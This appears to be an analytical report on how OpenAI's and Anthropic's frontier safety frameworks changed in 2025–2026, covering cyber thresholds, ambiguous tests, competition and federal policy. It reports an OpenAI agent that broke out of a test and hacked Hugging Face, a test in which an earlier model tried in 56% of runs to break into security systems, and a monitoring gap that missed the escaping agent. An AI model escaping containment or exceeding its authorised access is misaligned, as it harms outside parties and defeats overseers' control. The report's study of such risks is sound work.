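OpenAI's 2025 framework gave two ways for a model to reach the Critical cyber threshold. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, notes that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities and said very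 little about its tests.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra and paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributed the slowdown to those requirements in the framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold. Two days later, the company released it as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called the most capable model it had deployed broadly.

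*Path to Astra* explains how OpenAI reached its conclusion. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can write attacks for known software flaws. The company worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model and also found two unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It took control of the computer through a file opened in the browser, and in the operating system it went from ordinary user access to full administrator control.

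OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" systems, while these examples involve a browser and an operating system. The company must have judged that Astra could do the same elsewhere, and it applied the threshold before it had firm proof. Evidently, an imprecise threshold can influence the decisions of a company that is willing to err on the side of caution.

OpenAI developed a fuller threat model because of an accident in which one of its agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. The company described two routes to severe cyber harm. An attacker could misuse the model, or the model could take unauthorised actions without any malicious user, including before release. OpenAI then built a test for the second route from the hardest tasks in the evaluation the agent had escaped. The test gave models tempting opportunities to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the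 task. Astra never tried to do so, but the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions when it ran without its usual safeguards.

This threat model has an actor, a route, a target and a test with published results, which is more than the EU Code or SB 53 requires companies to make public. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had been working on threat models for autonomous replication and undermining safeguards since 2025, so it knew about the general danger before the escape gave it a particular sequence of events to test for.

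On August 18, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its framework to reflect the new safeguards. Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By late September, OpenAI wanted developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risk. The company said it was working on a framework for these practices.

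Anthropic has moved in a similar direction and now recommends that the industry rely on strong arguments that models are safe instead of fixed lists of safeguards. This could make threat models more important, because a developer can't make such an argument without describing what could go wrong. But it also makes it harder to hold companies to their word, because outsiders can more easily tell that a model has exceeded a limit than that an argument is too weak.

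xAI's June 2026 revision, which described cyberattackers more fully but dropped the company's numerical limits, had a similar effect. Google DeepMind's framework had already become less specific about both threats and limits in 2025, while Meta's is stronger on threats than on thresholds.

### Test results that no longer settle the question

The first reason Anthropic gave for its rewrite was that its tests no longer produced clear results. Its models had enough biological knowledge to pass most tests that were quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

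Some of OpenAI's cyber tests also stopped being informative, as Astra's perfect score shows. The company replaced them with tests that use newer flaws and expert attacks. Replacing tests is easier in cybersecurity than in biology, because testers can run an attack on an isolated computer and see whether it works. Nobody can safely test whether a novice could use a model to cause an epidemic, so researchers must infer it from safer tasks. Uninformative test results therefore explain vague biological thresholds better than vague cyber ones.

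Unclear results also don't explain everything Anthropic changed, since they alone didn't force it to drop its commitment to pause. When it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the old biological threshold, it introduced the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic argued that uncertainty inside the company made it harder to persuade other developers and governments to act.

The clearest link between test results and a change to a threshold involves automated research. Under Anthropic's old policy, a model crossed a threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that being sure of this was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement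 than the company would like.

Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold just as its models were getting close to it. The new one requires AI to double the pace of progress or, since July, to replace the company's whole research staff. Anthropic continued to examine the danger, because it had already begun writing sabotage risk reports for new frontier models instead of relying on whether they crossed the threshold. But the change removed an earlier warning to the public and a duty that could soon have applied to the company.

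Williams and Freund describe how a company has an incentive to conclude that its model hasn't crossed a threshold if crossing it would bring expensive safeguards or a pause. The rewrite was partly meant to remove that incentive. Weaker consequences should make it easier to be honest about a model's abilities. They could also make precise threat models more attractive, since describing a danger clearly is less risky for a company if it doesn't then have to stop. Anthropic's May revision is consistent with this but doesn't prove that the weaker commitments made the change possible.

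### Competition

Anthropic calls competition a collective action problem. If Anthropic paused to build safeguards while careless developers carried on, it could fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, while the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. The total risk might then be higher than if Anthropic had continued.

The argument depends on three assumptions: that rivals are close behind, that their safeguards are worse, and that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes others safer. The third is the most doubtful, because a company at the frontier also pressures its rivals to move faster. Anthropic admits that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for competition it expected.

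Anthropic did add some commitments that depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has a model that crosses the automated research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development or deployment until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match their overall safety or delay until it can.
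- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The most worrying case is a close race in which at least one company is careless. In that case, neither of the first two commitments applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are safe. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still choose to pause, but didn't commit the company to doing so.

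Competition had influenced the policy for years before this rewrite. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. In 2024, it widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 version made this dependence on competitors much more prominent. Williams and Freund point out that before 2026 Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't keep up, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them under certain conditions.

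*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework has a comparable exception for a rival's high-risk release. Astra was an important test of how much competition affected OpenAI, since other companies were also building models with strong cyber abilities. OpenAI didn't invoke the exception. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored.

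OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. It said the new safeguards had reduced the risk enough, and access to the most advanced cyber abilities was more limited. The dates alone don't show whether the company worked quickly or felt pressure to release. Competition did not stop OpenAI from applying its threshold, but it may have affected how long the company was willing to wait.

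OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposed shared safety standards while praising competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Anthropic also thinks independent outsiders should decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. Both companies now argue for rules that would also apply to their rivals. If governments adopted such rules, the argument for weaker individual commitments would be much less convincing.

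### Federal policy

Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" for the rewrite. It had hoped that governments would act in response to dangerous capabilities, but found that policymakers were prioritizing competitiveness and economic growth. Williams and Freund quote Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, as writing that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely".

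The federal government's public position at the time supports this account. In the same month as Anthropic's rewrite, the US delegation to the AI summit in India promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). An earlier summit in the same series had produced the commitments that led several companies to write their first frameworks.

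Federal politicians had also tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The threat to state law did not stop Anthropic or xAI from preparing for SB 53. Anthropic published its compliance framework eight days after the order, and xAI revised its framework before the end of the month.

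A weaker prospect of federal regulation could still have influenced the voluntary policies. Anthropic's old commitments relied partly on the hope that governments would eventually require the same of everyone. Without that prospect, a burdensome promise that binds only one company looks less attractive. This explains why Anthropic weakened its promises better than it explains the wording of its threat models, since a company can describe an attacker or a route to harm whether or not Congress regulates AI.

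The administration took more interest in frontier models during 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) mentions a June executive order on AI innovation and cybersecurity, as well as agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on classified military networks. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, it voluntarily informed the administration, a White House official told Axios.

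The June order led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI systems, but the government had not published it by September 9. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), advocacy groups that day urged President Trump to release the framework and objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access. ARI had also criticised weak enforcement of SB 53.

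Confidential federal reviews could lead companies to develop more detailed threat models, particularly for cyberattacks, where the government knows a great deal about real attackers. As with the EU Code, though, the companies' public frameworks might not change. Outsiders could not check what the federal reviewers asked for while the reviewers' own framework remained secret.

### Did the revisions weaken the frameworks?

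Critics, including Zvi Mowshowitz, said the change broke Anthropic's promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that many people had relied on those promises when making important decisions, and he described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle.

Williams and Freund, too, worried at first that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been expensive and public, so it could have convinced others that the danger was serious. A report in which the company admits the risk is too high but defends the release anyway would attract much less attention. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

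Supporters replied that the old promise had never been absolute. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post whose author writes in a personal capacity, argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The author concedes that readers could easily conclude that the company had bound itself. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct this impression. If the company benefited from it, pointing to an exception in a footnote is a poor defence.

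Anthropic's other, stronger defence is that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for future models. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promises by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but said this would defeat the purpose. Similarly, Williams and Freund came to see the update more favourably because they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company won't keep.

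Even so, Anthropic could have promised more. Williams and Freund suggest minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or mandatory board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. Currently, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report only when comparisons with other developers' risks play a major role in the decision to proceed.

Anthropic also sets its own safety goals and judges whether it has met them. By April 2, it had met two of these goals by launching research projects on security and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. This work may be useful, but it doesn't show that any risk has fallen. In July, Anthropic also narrowed internal scrutiny of its Risk Reports. It had promised the unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises it to at least 200 employees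 and a lightly redacted version to the rest. It said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

OpenAI faced a different charge, that it had underestimated its own models. Its monitoring system did not cover the agent that hacked Hugging Face. According to Constantin (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

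The monitoring failure shows why a better written threat model might not have been enough. OpenAI already considered it risky to give a powerful model tools and network access, but it concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought most dangerous and misjudged which work that was. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relies less on OpenAI predicting which task will go wrong.
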